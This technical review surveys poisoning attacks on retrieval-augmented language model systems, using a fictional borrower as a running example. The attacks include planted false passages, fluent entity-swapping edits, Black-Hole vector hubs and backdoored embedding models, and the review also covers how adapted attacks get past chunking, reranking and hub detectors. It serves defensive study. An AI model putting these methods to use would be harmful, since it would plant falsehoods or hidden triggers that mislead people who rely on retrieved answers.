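|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| Jumbled text, as in Zhong and colleagues | 99% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| False statement only | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Question and false statement | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

The first two rows show that getting a document retrieved does almost nothing by itself to produce a particular false answer. The third row is more worrying for anyone whose store accepts outside text, because on HotpotQA a false statement in ordinary prose took nearly all five places without any extra wording to attract the retriever. An attacker may not need a special technique if a store has few genuine passages that answer the question directly.

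The headline result is partly due to the attack planting five passages per question when the system retrieved only five. Planted passages filled 96% of the available places on NQ, so the language model received almost no genuine text to contradict them. The experiment mostly shows that a model will repeat planted text when it receives little else, as in the Tarnwick example, where two planted notes displaced both genuine records.

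Keeping the embedding model secret would not have helped much. The white-box version, which used the retriever's parameters to optimise the wording, also scored 97% on NQ with PaLM 2, and the black-box version scored 95% to 97% across three retrievers. However, the attacker needed to know the target question.

Zou and colleagues mention one possible target, a false report that a company faces bankruptcy. They suggest that attackers could plant text by editing Wikipedia, publishing web pages or working inside the organisation, and they cite an estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Their experiments did not test whether an editor or moderator would remove the planted text.

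### Every question about one name

In a concept attack, the attacker picks a subject and tries to make a planted passage appear for any question about it, without needing to know the question. This target is broader than the single questions in *PoisonedRAG* but narrower than that of Zhong and colleagues, whose passages are almost universal. Ben-Tov and Sharif developed a search method called GASLITE for such attacks in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) and used it again to test their toolkit.

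The *TROPT* test targeted the concept of Harry Potter. Ben-Tov and Sharif used 61 search queries about it to optimise 10 passages, each containing a malicious statement followed by words chosen to attract the retriever. They added these to MS MARCO, a collection of more than 8 million web passages, and tried 62 other queries about Harry Potter. At least one planted passage reached the top 10 for 72% to 76% of these queries on the two embedding models they attacked, E5 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. E5's parameters are public, but outsiders can use OpenAI's model only by sending it text, so the researchers had to find effective words for it by trying random replacements.

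The test shows that keeping a commercial model's parameters secret doesn't prevent concept attacks. It covered only one concept and didn't measure whether a language model would repeat the malicious statements.

If the concept is a company, the attacker targets every question that mentions it, such as who owns it, whether it pays its debts and whether it is under sanctions. The attacker can write sample questions without seeing any real ones. A successful passage could then be retrieved in a credit check, a supplier review and a sanctions search.

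One passage is unlikely to answer all those questions, so the generation condition is harder to meet than in *PoisonedRAG*. A concept attack is better suited to a claim that affects many answers, such as a false report of insolvency. A false statement that the company now trades under another firm's name could do more damage, because the model might treat genuine records of the other firm as evidence about the company. Software that builds a knowledge graph from the documents could also store the false link.

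It is hard to predict how well the Harry Potter result would carry over to a small company. The attacker would have far fewer genuine passages to outscore, but embedding models often represent rare names poorly, as the EntityQuestions benchmark showed. Questions about Tarnwick Freight Ltd might therefore embed near other questions about debts or ownership instead of near each other, leaving no tight cluster to target. The attacker's passage might also appear for questions about Tarnwick Freight Services Ltd. A passage targeting a person with a common name could appear in searches about other people with that name.

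### Retrievers built on large language models

Most of the early attacks targeted small retrievers from before 2023. Newer retrievers are often large language models retrained to produce embeddings. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) attacked eight retrievers using an improved form of HotFlip and full access to each model's parameters. They sorted training questions into clusters, wrote one jumbled passage for each cluster and tested the passages on other questions. The table gives the share of test questions for which at least one of 50 planted passages reached the top 20.

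| Retriever | Type | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Smaller encoder | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | Smaller encoder | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | Language model | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | Language model | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | Language model | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 | Language model | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | Language model | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
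| GTE | Language model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Contriever scores passages by dot product without fixing the length of the vectors, so an attacker can raise a passage's score for many questions at once by making its vector longer. Cosine similarity prevents this because it ignores vector length. Contriever was the main retriever in *PoisonedRAG* and several later attack studies, so their results come from a retriever that is unusually easy to attack.

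The newer retrievers did much better overall but varied widely, and Li and colleagues could not explain GTE's perfect score. Unlike most language models, GTE processes text in both directions, so they converted a small Qwen3 model to do the same. They also trained a version whose embeddings were more spread out. Neither change made the model consistently more robust. Larger models may be slightly more robust. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded on 25.1% of questions against the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and 11.0% against the largest (8 billion).

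Li and colleagues tested an attacker without access to the target model by optimising passages for one retriever and planting them in the store of another. For every pairing of the eight retrievers, fewer than 1% of questions returned any of the planted passages. They did not test a stronger black-box attack, in which the attacker trains a copy of the target model and optimises passages against the copy.

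These low rates are reassuring about jumbled text aimed at random questions, but they are weaker evidence about concept attacks, where the questions are more similar to each other, or about passages that actually discuss the question. A good retriever should rank a clear, direct answer to the user's question highly even if the answer is false, because similarity doesn't measure accuracy.

### Planted passages that read normally

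Jumbled passages are easy for people and filters to spot. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) describes an attack that plants text designed to look ordinary. The attack starts with the passage that already ranks first for the target question. A search changes several words at a time, favouring versions that stay close to the question and rejecting those that no longer read fluently. A language model then adds a sentence, written in the style of the passage, that contains the false answer.

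Qian planted one passage per question, which competed with genuine text for retrieval. In a store of 361,000 Wikipedia passages, the planted passage reached the top 10 for 84.6% of questions, and the system endorsed the false answer for 57.5%, according to a GPT-4 judge. In MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages, the figures were 81.3% and 54.8%. The language model received only the top five results, which included the planted passage for 76.8% of the Wikipedia questions, so it endorsed the false answer in roughly three quarters of the cases where it received that passage.

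The word changes were necessary. When Qian added the false sentence to the top-ranked passage without adapting the rest, the passage stayed in the top 10 for only 38.2% of questions. A passage's embedding depends on its whole text, so one new sentence can shift it enough to lower the passage's rank. An attacker who only inserts a false sentence into a high-ranking document may therefore fail.

Qian measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns the wording a higher probability. The attack's passages averaged 32.4, close to the 28.4 of genuine passages and far below the 847 of passages made with the method of Zhong and colleagues. Ten annotators with research experience in language processing also rated 150 passages of each kind. They flagged 14.7% of the *SilentRetrieval* passages as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of genuine ones, 56.7% of *PoisonedRAG* passages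 and 83.3% of jumbled ones. The gap between 14.7% and 7.3% was not statistically significant, but a larger sample might well confirm it. The annotators judged how the passages read and did not check their claims against a company register.

Readable passages also transferred better to other retrievers. Those optimised for Contriever reached the top 10 for an average of 64.7% of questions on five other systems, including commercial models from OpenAI and Cohere, whereas Li and colleagues found rates below 1% for jumbled text. This is probably because any reasonable embedding model will place a passage on the right subject close to the question, while jumbled text exploits the quirks of one model.

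A larger store made the attack less effective but didn't stop it. As the store grew from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the share of questions with a planted passage in the top 10 fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, and the share of false answers fell from 59.8% to 41.5%. Qian also found that the attack tended to fail on well-known constants such as the speed of light, where the language model's own knowledge overrode the passage. A model will usually have no such knowledge of a small borrower's payment history. The language models in these tests were old and fairly weak by late-2026 standards, so the rates of false answers may not hold for current ones.

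In *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2026) created false passages by replacing the names in genuine ones. If the correct answer is a person, the attack looks for people's names in the passage and tries other words in their place. It keeps versions that stay similar to the question and make the correct answer less likely. The edited text can keep the original's structure and subject while attributing its facts to somebody else, which is close to the mistaken identity a lender would worry about.

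The attack worked particularly well on PopQA, a set of questions about individual entities. On 100 of these questions, GPT-4o was 92% accurate with genuine passages and 70% accurate without retrieval. After the attack, its accuracy fell below the no-retrieval level, to between 7% and 48% depending on which language model had written the false passages.

### What happens after chunking and reranking

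Many attack studies store each planted text whole and pass the retriever's results straight to the language model, but deployed systems often split documents into chunks and rerank the results. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three published attacks with and without these steps. The table shows the share of NQ questions for which GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer.

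| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG*, black-box version | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| *The RAG Paradox* | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| Adapted attack by Nie and colleagues | 92.8% | 92.2% |

Nie and colleagues give two reasons why the published attacks collapsed. Chunking can separate the part of a passage that makes it rank high from the part that contains the false answer. The retriever then ranks the harmless chunk high and the chunk with the false answer low. Reranking can also demote text that resembles the question overall but doesn't clearly answer it.

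They measured the first effect by dividing the score of a document's best chunk by the score of the whole document. With chunks of 128 characters, the median for *PoisonedRAG* was 0.32. But 128 characters is about twenty words, and even the largest chunks in the study had 512 characters. OpenAI's default of 800 tokens is roughly six times as long. The passages that Zou and colleagues planted were a few dozen words long, so each would fit into one such chunk. Splitting documents into chunks of ordinary size is therefore not a reliable way to break up short planted texts.

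Reranking had a much smaller effect in Qian's experiments. A small reranker reduced the share of questions with a *SilentRetrieval* passage in the top 10 from 84.6% to 73.2%, and the share of false answers from 57.5% to 46.8%. The top-10 share was 68.4% with the best of the larger rerankers, and 67.3% with a combination of keyword search, embeddings and the small reranker. The two studies used different attacks, and fluent passages probably survive reranking better than awkward ones. Even so, *PoisonedRAG*'s poor results in Nie and colleagues' tests are surprising, since its passages state an answer directly and rerankers rank such text higher.

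Attackers can also adapt their passages to chunking and reranking. Nie and colleagues designed passages in which each part names the subject and contains the false answer, so that any chunk works alone. They optimised the wording against a substitute reranker as well as a retriever, and tested the attack with different chunk sizes and boundaries. The attack doesn't need access to the victim's models, but its main version requires open models similar in general design to the victim's.

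The adapted attack kept almost all of its success after chunking and reranking. It was weaker with the smallest chunks, succeeding 80% to 86% of the time when the system embedded each chunk separately. Success was lower, at 70% to 77%, when the system processed the whole document before dividing it, because each chunk's vector then also reflected the surrounding text. Without the substitute reranker, success on NQ fell from 92.2% to 55.8%. Nie and colleagues call the reranker the most important component, but success fell further, to 43.4%, when they removed the part that keeps each chunk focused on the question.

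Qian also adapted *SilentRetrieval* to the small reranker, which raised its top-10 share from 73.2% to 79.4% but increased the time needed to write each passage from 15 minutes to 42. Chunking and reranking therefore offer useful protection against attackers who copy a published method, but less against attackers who prepare for these defenses.

### Why success rates cannot be compared directly

The *PoisonedRAG* results show how much the measured success of one attack can vary. All the figures in the table are for its black-box version or a single-passage adaptation of it, on NQ questions.

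| Study | Conditions | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Five planted texts per question, PaLM 2 | The output contains the false answer | 97% |
| Qian | One planted text per question, Llama 2 | The output contains the false answer | 64.3% |
| Qian | Same as above | GPT-4 judges that the output endorses the false answer | 48.2% |
| Li, Zhang and Zhang | GPT-4o, four models used to write the texts | A planted text outscores genuine text and makes the correct answer less likely | 19.8% to 59.0% |
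| Nie and colleagues | GPT-4o, no chunking or reranking | The output matches the false answer | 88.2% |
| Nie and colleagues | GPT-4o, chunking and reranking | The output matches the false answer | 13.3% |

The number of planted texts matters mainly relative to the number retrieved. If a system retrieves five texts, five planted texts can fill every place, while a single one has to compete with up to four genuine texts. The retriever also matters, as the gap between Contriever and GTE shows. To conclude anything about their own system from a 97% attack success rate, a system builder needs to know which retriever was used and how many texts were planted and retrieved.

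An attack's measured success rate also depends on how the test defines a false answer. A check for certain words would count "there is no evidence that Tarnwick Freight Ltd is insolvent" as a success for an attacker whose chosen answer was "insolvent". In Qian's test, replacing the word check with a judge lowered the success rate by 16 points. Zou and colleagues found a smaller difference when they read the outputs themselves. With GPT-4 as the language model, success on NQ fell from 97% to 92%.

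An attack can succeed by some measures without changing the final answer. Li, Zhang and Zhang also tested the white-box version of *PoisonedRAG*, and 89.8% of its planted texts met both of their conditions on NQ. GPT-4o still answered 83% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% without the attack. A planted text can make the correct answer less likely without changing what the model writes.

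The upper figure of 76% in the Harry Potter test has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points because it comes from only 62 queries. Those queries all concern one famous name, and the margin doesn't account for how results might differ for an obscure borrower's name.

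## Stored vectors and embedding models that have been tampered with

An attacker who can only add text is limited to vectors that some wording can produce. An attacker who can write to the vector store directly can pair any vector with any text. An attacker who supplies the embedding model can change which documents match a question without altering the store. In both cases every stored document may read normally, so a filter that checks only the wording may find nothing wrong.

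### Hubs

Hubs, which are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries, also occur without an attack. In 2010, Radovanović and colleagues found them in many kinds of data, according to *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025), and later researchers found them in text embeddings too. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) explains that a vector near the centre of a dataset is close to all the others, so it ranks high for many queries, while other items rarely appear in any results.

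*HypRAG* (2026) measured an extreme case of hubness, using 100,000 web passages and 6,980 queries that each returned ten results. With one version of an experimental encoder, 97.45% of the passages never appeared. The queries could have returned at most 69,800 different passages, but they returned only 2,550. The study presents this version as a failure and proposes a better one, so the figure doesn't show how severe hubness usually is.

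Natural hubs can cause mistakes about entities. For example, a general passage about missed payments could outrank a borrower's own record whenever an analyst asks whether that borrower has missed a payment.

### Why a vector at the centre is close to everything

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a property of high-dimensional space to create hubs by planting vectors at central points.

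Suppose each vector is a list of d numbers that vary independently, each with variance v. The squared distance from a vector to the centre averages d × v, and the squared distance between two vectors averages 2 × d × v because both vary. With a few dimensions, chance places some pairs much closer than this average. These chance differences largely cancel out over hundreds of dimensions, so nearly all pairs are about equally far apart, and a vector's closest neighbour can be further away than the centre. The centre is almost empty in real stores, so a vector planted there has no genuine competitors in the same spot.

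Li and colleagues prove a version of this for vectors drawn from a normal distribution. Let m₁ be the total variance across all dimensions, m₂ the sum of the squared variances along the distribution's main directions, and L the largest of those variances. For n stored vectors and a permitted failure probability δ, define t₁ = ln(2/δ) and t₂ = ln(2(n − 1)/δ). The condition is

2 × (m₁ − 2√(m₂t₂)) > (1 − 1/n) × (m₁ + 2√(m₂t₁) + 2Lt₁)

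If this inequality holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ, a given stored vector is closer to the average of all n vectors than to any other stored vector. The left side is a lower bound on the squared distance to the nearest neighbour, and the right side is an upper bound on the squared distance to the average. The square-root terms allow for chance variation. The number of vectors appears in t₂ because a larger store is more likely to contain a close neighbour.

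For example, if 100,000 vectors vary equally in 1,000 independent directions, with m₁ scaled to 1 and δ set to 0.05, then m₂ and L are both 0.001. The left side is 1.51 and the right side is 1.13, so the condition holds. With only 100 directions, the left side falls to 0.44 and the right side rises to 1.46, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although the centre may still be the nearest point for many vectors.

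Cosine similarity produces the same effect. If all vectors have length 1, a vector's average cosine similarity to the stored vectors equals its similarity to the centre's direction multiplied by the length of the average vector. That length is below 1 unless all the stored vectors are identical. If the length is 0.6, the stored vectors have an average similarity of 0.36 to each other and 0.60 to the centre's direction, a gap of 0.24. Li and colleagues measured gaps of 0.23 to 0.24 for three embedding models. But to rank first, a planted vector has to be closer to the query than every genuine vector is, which is harder than being closer than average.

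Real embeddings fit the theorem only partly, because they vary much more in some directions than in others and cluster by topic. Li and colleagues tested three sizes of the BGE model on stores of 100 to 100,000 documents. The centre of the whole store was the nearest point for most vectors when the store was small, but this share fell as the store grew. When they divided the store into clusters of about 100 vectors, the cluster centres were nearest for more than 84% of vectors by ordinary distance and more than 74% by cosine, at every store size. Questions that were not in the store showed a similar pattern.

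### The Black-Hole Attack

The attack therefore targets the centre of each cluster instead of the centre of the whole store. Li and colleagues call it the Black-Hole Attack because the planted vectors draw in queries from all around them. They planted vectors equal to 1% of the store and tested the attack with three embedding models, Contriever, BGE and GTE. The attacker could copy every stored vector but did not know any of the users' questions. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the three models, using exact search.

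| Collection | Share of top-10 places held by planted vectors | Share of queries with at least one planted vector in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.1% to 77.0% | 90.4% to 94.4% |
| Natural Questions | 47.2% to 57.9% | 69.9% to 80.3% |
| MS MARCO | 29.6% to 54.9% | 46.2% to 72.1% |

The harm looks different in the two columns. The highest success rate, 94.4%, came from BGE on HotpotQA, where planted vectors held 72.7% of the places, so the language model would still receive between two and three genuine passages out of ten on average. The faster, approximate search methods that large stores use gave similar results, so changing the index is not a defence.

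The attack also needs far more planted items than the text-based attacks. One percent of the MS MARCO collection is about 90,000 vectors. Li and colleagues repeated the test on a store of 138 million documents, where 1% is nearly 1.4 million, and planted vectors took 64% of the top-10 places. With Contriever and 0.1% planted, the planted vectors' share of the top 10 fell to 41% on HotpotQA, 17% on Natural Questions and 15% on MS MARCO. An administrator might well notice a sudden upload of 90,000 records, but not if they arrive as part of a large dataset the organisation chose to import.

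The other main obstacle is getting write access to the vectors. Many systems accept only text and compute the embedding themselves, so someone who submits a document cannot choose its vector. The attack requires a stolen database credential, an insider, an interface that accepts ready-made vectors, or a poisoned dataset.

The attack can also work without read access to the store. Li and colleagues embedded questions from public datasets with the same model as the target store, clustered them, and used the cluster centres instead of vectors based on the store. These centres took more than 30% of the top-10 places in 10 of 14 collections. On HotpotQA they took 93%, compared with 77% for the version that used the stored vectors. Questions tend to embed in a somewhat different region from documents, so vectors based on other people's questions can be closer to new questions than vectors based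 on the store. The method did poorly on the other four collections, where questions and documents had very similar embeddings.

The attack was also weaker when the store held genuine documents very similar to the question. A question about a well-documented company, phrased much like its records, should therefore be safer than a vague question about an obscure borrower. Li and colleagues did not test questions about individual companies.

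A planted vector can carry any text, but the experiments on final answers measured how much accuracy fell, not whether the language model repeated a chosen falsehood. The attack reduced F1, which scores the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA. On two similar question sets, F1 fell from 44.5 to 33.3 for 2WikiMQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 for MuSiQue. For a lender, the most likely result would be a missing entity, because the borrower's record drops out of the top results.

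An attacker who can write vectors could mislead people about a single company without using hubs. One vector planted close to the expected questions about Tarnwick Freight Ltd would be enough to compete with the company's record. Most defences look for items that appear too often, so they may miss this vector, which would attract few other queries.

### Hubs aimed at one concept

Researchers first demonstrated powerful planted hubs in image and audio search. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) slightly changed the pixels of an ordinary image, so that it looked much the same to a person but had a different embedding. They used 100 image captions to choose the target embedding, then tested the altered image in a gallery of 5,000 images with 25,000 captions as queries. It ranked first for 21,136 queries on average, compared with 102 for the strongest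 natural hub.

One reason is that text and images form separate groups even in models designed to embed them together. In ImageBind, the model Zhang and colleagues tested, the average cosine similarity between an image and its own caption was only 0.311. They moved the altered image close to the centre of the captions, which gave it an average similarity of 0.392 to all of them, so it matched a typical caption better than the correct image did.

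Using images to search for other images was less vulnerable. Planted hubs ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, although they reached the top ten for 87.7%. The caption results therefore shouldn't be applied directly to text search, where questions and documents are usually closer together than captions and images are.

Zhang and colleagues also made hubs for a single concept, which are more relevant to attacks on an entity. A hub for all captions containing one word ranked first for 28.6% of those captions and reached the top ten for 61.7%, compared with only 0.7% of captions in general. Hubs for a cluster of captions with related meanings ranked first for all of them, but also for 8.6% of captions in general. Hubs made with captions from three other datasets still ranked first for 72% to 97% of the matching captions.

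The researchers also tested an image search program from the vector database company Pinecone without knowing its exact embedding model. Their hub ranked first for 7.5% of queries and reached the top five for 31.7%. Against unknown models, hubs made with three substitute models ranked first for about 77% of captions when one substitute closely resembled the target in design, and for at most 0.2% when none did.

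### Correcting scores for hubs

The simplest defence lowers the scores of items that are close to everything. A common method, described in *MINER* (2026), a study of image search, replaces the similarity s(q, d) between query q and stored item d with

2 × s(q, d) − r(q) − r(d)

where r(q) is the average similarity between the query and its k nearest stored items, and r(d) is the average similarity between the item and its k nearest queries. *MINER* sets k to 10. Suppose a planted hub scores 0.80 for a question and a genuine record scores 0.76. The hub's average similarity to its nearest queries is 0.78 and the record's is 0.55. If r(q) is 0.70, the corrected scores are 0.12 for the hub and 0.27 for the record, so the genuine record now ranks first.

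The correction needs a collection of typical queries. *MINER* used all the queries in its test, but a live system has to rely on past queries. If few of those are about the attacker's chosen concept, a hub for that concept will have a low average and receive little penalty.

Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in a related method, querybank normalisation. The method reduced the share of captions for which a universal hub ranked first from 85.1% to 0%. But the share fell only from 28.6% to 22.9% for hubs aimed at one word, and from 100% to 95.3% for hubs aimed at a cluster. The full method also has to update its calculations whenever the gallery changes. A variant that needs less computation let universal hubs into the top ten for 45.2% of captions, compared with 12.2% for the full method.

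Other corrections transform the vectors themselves and need no queries. Li and colleagues tested three of them against the Black-Hole Attack on Contriever embeddings. Without a correction, planted vectors took up 77% of the top-10 results on HotpotQA, 55% on MS MARCO and 53% on Natural Questions. The table gives the range across these three collections. Recall is the share of the correct results that the search still returned.

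| Correction | Share of places held by planted vectors | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score normalisation | 65.4% to 83.1% | 85.8% to 89.7% |
| Centred L2 normalisation | 1.7% to 12.3% | 58.7% to 76.7% |
| noHub | 0.7% to 47.3% | 5.5% to 11.4% |

Z-score normalisation made the attack worse on all three collections, and noHub made the search nearly useless. Centred L2 normalisation, which subtracts the average vector and rescales each vector to length 1, stopped most of the attack but lost a quarter to two fifths of the right search results. That would be a poor choice for a bank with no evidence of an attack, since losing the right borrower's record is one of the failures it wants to prevent.

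### Counting how often each item appears

An organisation can look for individual hubs and remove them instead of changing every score. Li and colleagues tested a simple version that uses a small sample of the stored vectors as test queries, counts how often each stored vector appears in the results, and removes those that appear unusually often.

| Collection | Attack based on stored vectors, before and after removal | Attack based on public questions, before and after removal |
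|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% → 7.1% | 93.4% → 91.9% |
| MS MARCO | 54.9% → 1.5% | 39.0% → 17.4% |
| Natural Questions | 52.9% → 1.6% | 81.5% → 68.1% |

The percentages are the planted vectors' share of top-10 places. Recall stayed at about 95%, and the test queries took between 1 and 17 seconds with fast approximate search. This method is much better than correcting all the scores, but only against an attacker who used the stored vectors. Planted vectors based on public questions lie near other questions, so test queries drawn from documents rarely find them. Adding real user questions to the sample would be an obvious improvement, but Li and colleagues do not report testing this.

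SeCon-RAG, a published filter that flags vectors too close to cluster centres, had a similar weakness. In its best reported setting, it caught 98.3% of the planted vectors when the attacker used stored vectors, but only 13.5% when the attacker used public questions. A defender who tests only the first attack, which assumes full read access, could therefore badly overestimate the filter's protection.

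### Whether to scan topic by topic

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate scanner. Most of the team works at Cisco, which has released the software. The scanner takes its test queries from random stored items, cluster centres and, where available, real user questions. It counts how often each item appears in the results, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches. It then compares each count with the median, which a few extreme hubs cannot distort much.

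The scanner also checks how many different subjects are covered by the queries that retrieve an item. On this measure, which runs from 0 to 1, hubs designed to attract all queries scored 0.92 and hubs designed for one topic scored 0.06. A stability check tests whether an item keeps appearing in the results after small random changes to the queries.

Habler and colleagues planted ten universal hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. The ten most suspicious items included nine of the hubs, and the top twenty included all ten, along with ten false alarms. In a collection of financial text, the five most suspicious items were the five planted hubs.

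Hubs aimed at one topic were harder to catch. In one test, Habler and colleagues placed 10 of them in a store with 15 harmless universal hubs. A scan of the whole store found none of the 10 because the harmless hubs filled the review list. A scan that used only queries about the targeted topic found all 10. The researchers conclude that organisations should scan the whole store and then individual topics.

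Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, reach the opposite conclusion. They check each document before it enters the store, which avoids the gap between a document's arrival and the next scan. A fixed set of sample queries, called sentinels, each has a threshold equal to the score of its tenth-best stored document. The check computes

h(d) = (number of sentinels for which document d would enter the top 10) / (total number of sentinels)

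and sends the document for review if h(d) reaches a cutoff. The researchers set the cutoff so that about 1% of ordinary documents would fail. They then compared this global check with one that calculated the rate separately for each of 500 topics and used the most suspicious topic.

In tests on 100,000 financial and medical documents, the global check and the topic check both caught every planted hub at the main attack setting, including hubs aimed at one topic. When the attacker tried harder to avoid other topics, both caught 92.5% of the hubs that still worked. Checking by topic did not improve detection with any of five embedding models. On jumbled text written to act as a hub, the global check caught an average of 91% and the topic check 85%.

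Pathak and Sharma attribute this to the shape of the embedding space. The vectors for questions about different topics still point in broadly similar directions, so moving a document closer to all the questions on one topic also moves it closer to many others. They searched for vectors that were prominent in one topic and nearly invisible elsewhere, and found none.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Habler and colleagues limited the number of items a person could review, while Pathak and Sharma sent every document above a cutoff for review. The Cisco scanner ranked the topic hubs above nearly all ordinary documents, but they missed the review list because 15 stronger hubs ranked higher. A fixed cutoff could have flagged all 25 hubs. Pathak and Sharma also ran the Cisco scanner on their own documents, and it caught every hub with or without topic scanning, so their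 test could not show any benefit from adding it.

They also report an exception in which a working hub could escape both checks, in a narrow, isolated subject (a collection of COVID-19 research with only 50 queries). The topic check did worse than the global one there because genuine documents in such a subject also appear for many of the same queries. A company's sanctions files or shipping records might form a similarly isolated group. Scanning by topic is probably worth trying when reviewers can handle only a short list and already suspect a particular subject, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it to find hubs that a global check would miss.

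False alarms are a bigger practical problem. Pathak and Sharma's check flagged only 1.1% of genuine overview passages and 1.2% of random documents, but it flagged 862 of the 1,000 strongest natural hubs. A document reaches the cutoff by entering the top ten for only about four of the 5,571 sentinels. The documents that users retrieve most often are therefore the most likely to be quarantined, and someone has to decide from their source whether to admit them. The check takes only about 3% of the time needed to add a document.

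Habler and colleagues ran their scanner on a million genuine web passages to estimate its false-alarm rate. The top 0.1% scored between 5.0 and 10, while planted hubs in their other experiments scored 13 to 17. Those hubs were in collections of about 5,000 items, however, and might score differently among a million passages. Even if the gap held, reviewing the top 0.1% would mean reading 1,000 passages.

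Neither study settles how well these checks would work against an attacker who plans for them. Habler and colleagues leave such attackers to future work. Pathak and Sharma assumed an attacker who knew the defence, but they did not test an attack that spread its influence over many weaker documents. Their check's performance also depended on the embedding model, and with E5 it caught only 58% of topic hubs.

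Both hub-detection checks also protect against broad disruption much better than against a false record about one obscure borrower. A planted note that appears only for questions about Tarnwick Freight Ltd would not appear for any sentinel unless one mentioned the company. If the defender added such sentinels, the company's genuine record would appear for them too, and the defender could not use the count to distinguish it from the note.

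### Backdoored embedding models

An attacker can also tamper with the embedding model, for example by training in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Tran and colleagues distinguish these backdoors from attacks that only plant documents designed to match a trigger. Both can look normal in everyday use, but only a trained backdoor remains after an administrator deletes every suspicious document.

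A backdoor in an embedding model can change the vectors of documents or of questions, depending on how the attacker trains the model. Li and colleagues describe models that place any document containing the trigger near a chosen point, so that malicious text appears related to harmless questions. Other backdoors change the question's vector, so that the search returns the wrong documents.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested backdoors in the second group on systems that search several times before answering. In these systems, a language model reads the first results, writes a new query and decides whether to continue. The researchers assumed that a victim downloads a retriever from a public repository and uses it to index their own trustworthy documents. The attacker cannot add or edit those documents and does not control the language model.

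The researchers backdoored two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, to return unhelpful passages when a trigger appeared in the question. They tested 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. The table shows F1 scores on HotpotQA, with the range across three triggers.

| Retriever | Original model | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 55.5 | 54.0 to 55.9 | 25.0 to 26.2 |
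| Contriever | 51.0 | 51.1 to 52.9 | 24.7 to 26.6 |

Across both datasets, the trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. Without it, scores changed by at most 1.92 points, and some backdoored models scored slightly higher than the originals. An organisation would therefore learn almost nothing about whether a model has a backdoor from its score on a standard test.

Some of the triggers were ordinary words that appear in genuine questions, so the attacker does not need to control what users type. Xu and colleagues also review two earlier backdoors, one triggered by a chosen topic and the other by common grammatical errors. If a topic can serve as a trigger, a company name might too, though the study did not test this.

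Another of their attacks keeps one existing document in the results even as the language model changes its queries during the search. Of the attacks, this one most resembles mistaken identity. A backdoor could make the record of Tarnwick Freight Services Ltd appear whenever a question contains the trigger, even though both companies' records are genuine and unchanged. An auditor who compared the store with the original files would find no difference.

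A language model cannot recover a record that the search never returned, even if it detects the wrong registration number. Searching again does not reliably fix this, because every round sends the retriever the original question, including its trigger.

Tools that look for backdoors can also miss them. Xu and colleagues found that an attacker can weaken the signals that several established detection methods use while keeping the harmful behaviour. A practical alternative might be to run the same questions through a second retriever from an unrelated supplier and investigate those where the results differ sharply. This would require a second set of embeddings and produce false alarms, since retrievers that haven't been tampered with also disagree, particularly on rare names.

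### Shared embeddings and missing integrity checks

An organisation can import tampered vectors by downloading a dataset that contains them. Repositories such as Hugging Face offer datasets that include embeddings as well as text, so users don't have to compute their own. Li and colleagues tested the Black-Hole Attack on three such datasets, with embeddings from OpenAI, GTE and E5 models. Planted vectors made up 71% to 76% of the top-10 results, and at least one appeared there for 94% to 99% of queries. The attacker did not need to run an embedding model or access anyone's database.

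These experiments show that a poisoned dataset would work, but not that anyone has distributed one. In their case for hub detection, Habler and colleagues mention two real systems, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google's Gemini. Security companies demonstrated attacks on both using documents with misleading text or hidden instructions, not manipulated vectors.

Recomputing embeddings from the text removes vectors that an attacker planted directly, replacing them with the vectors the text actually produces. Li and colleagues consider this effective but too resource-intensive to do often for a whole store. An organisation that imports a dataset, however, needs to do it only once, before the data go live. Recomputing does not protect against a backdoor in the embedding model, and it leaves malicious text in place, which can still rank high for questions it resembles.

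Checking a random sample would take much less work. If 1% of the vectors do not match their text, a sample of 300 records has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.1% do not match, the sample needs about 3,000 records for the same chance. The check requires the original text and the same version of the embedding model, and it could miss planted vectors that lie close to the correct ones. It would also almost certainly miss a single borrower's altered vector, so high-risk records would need individual checks.

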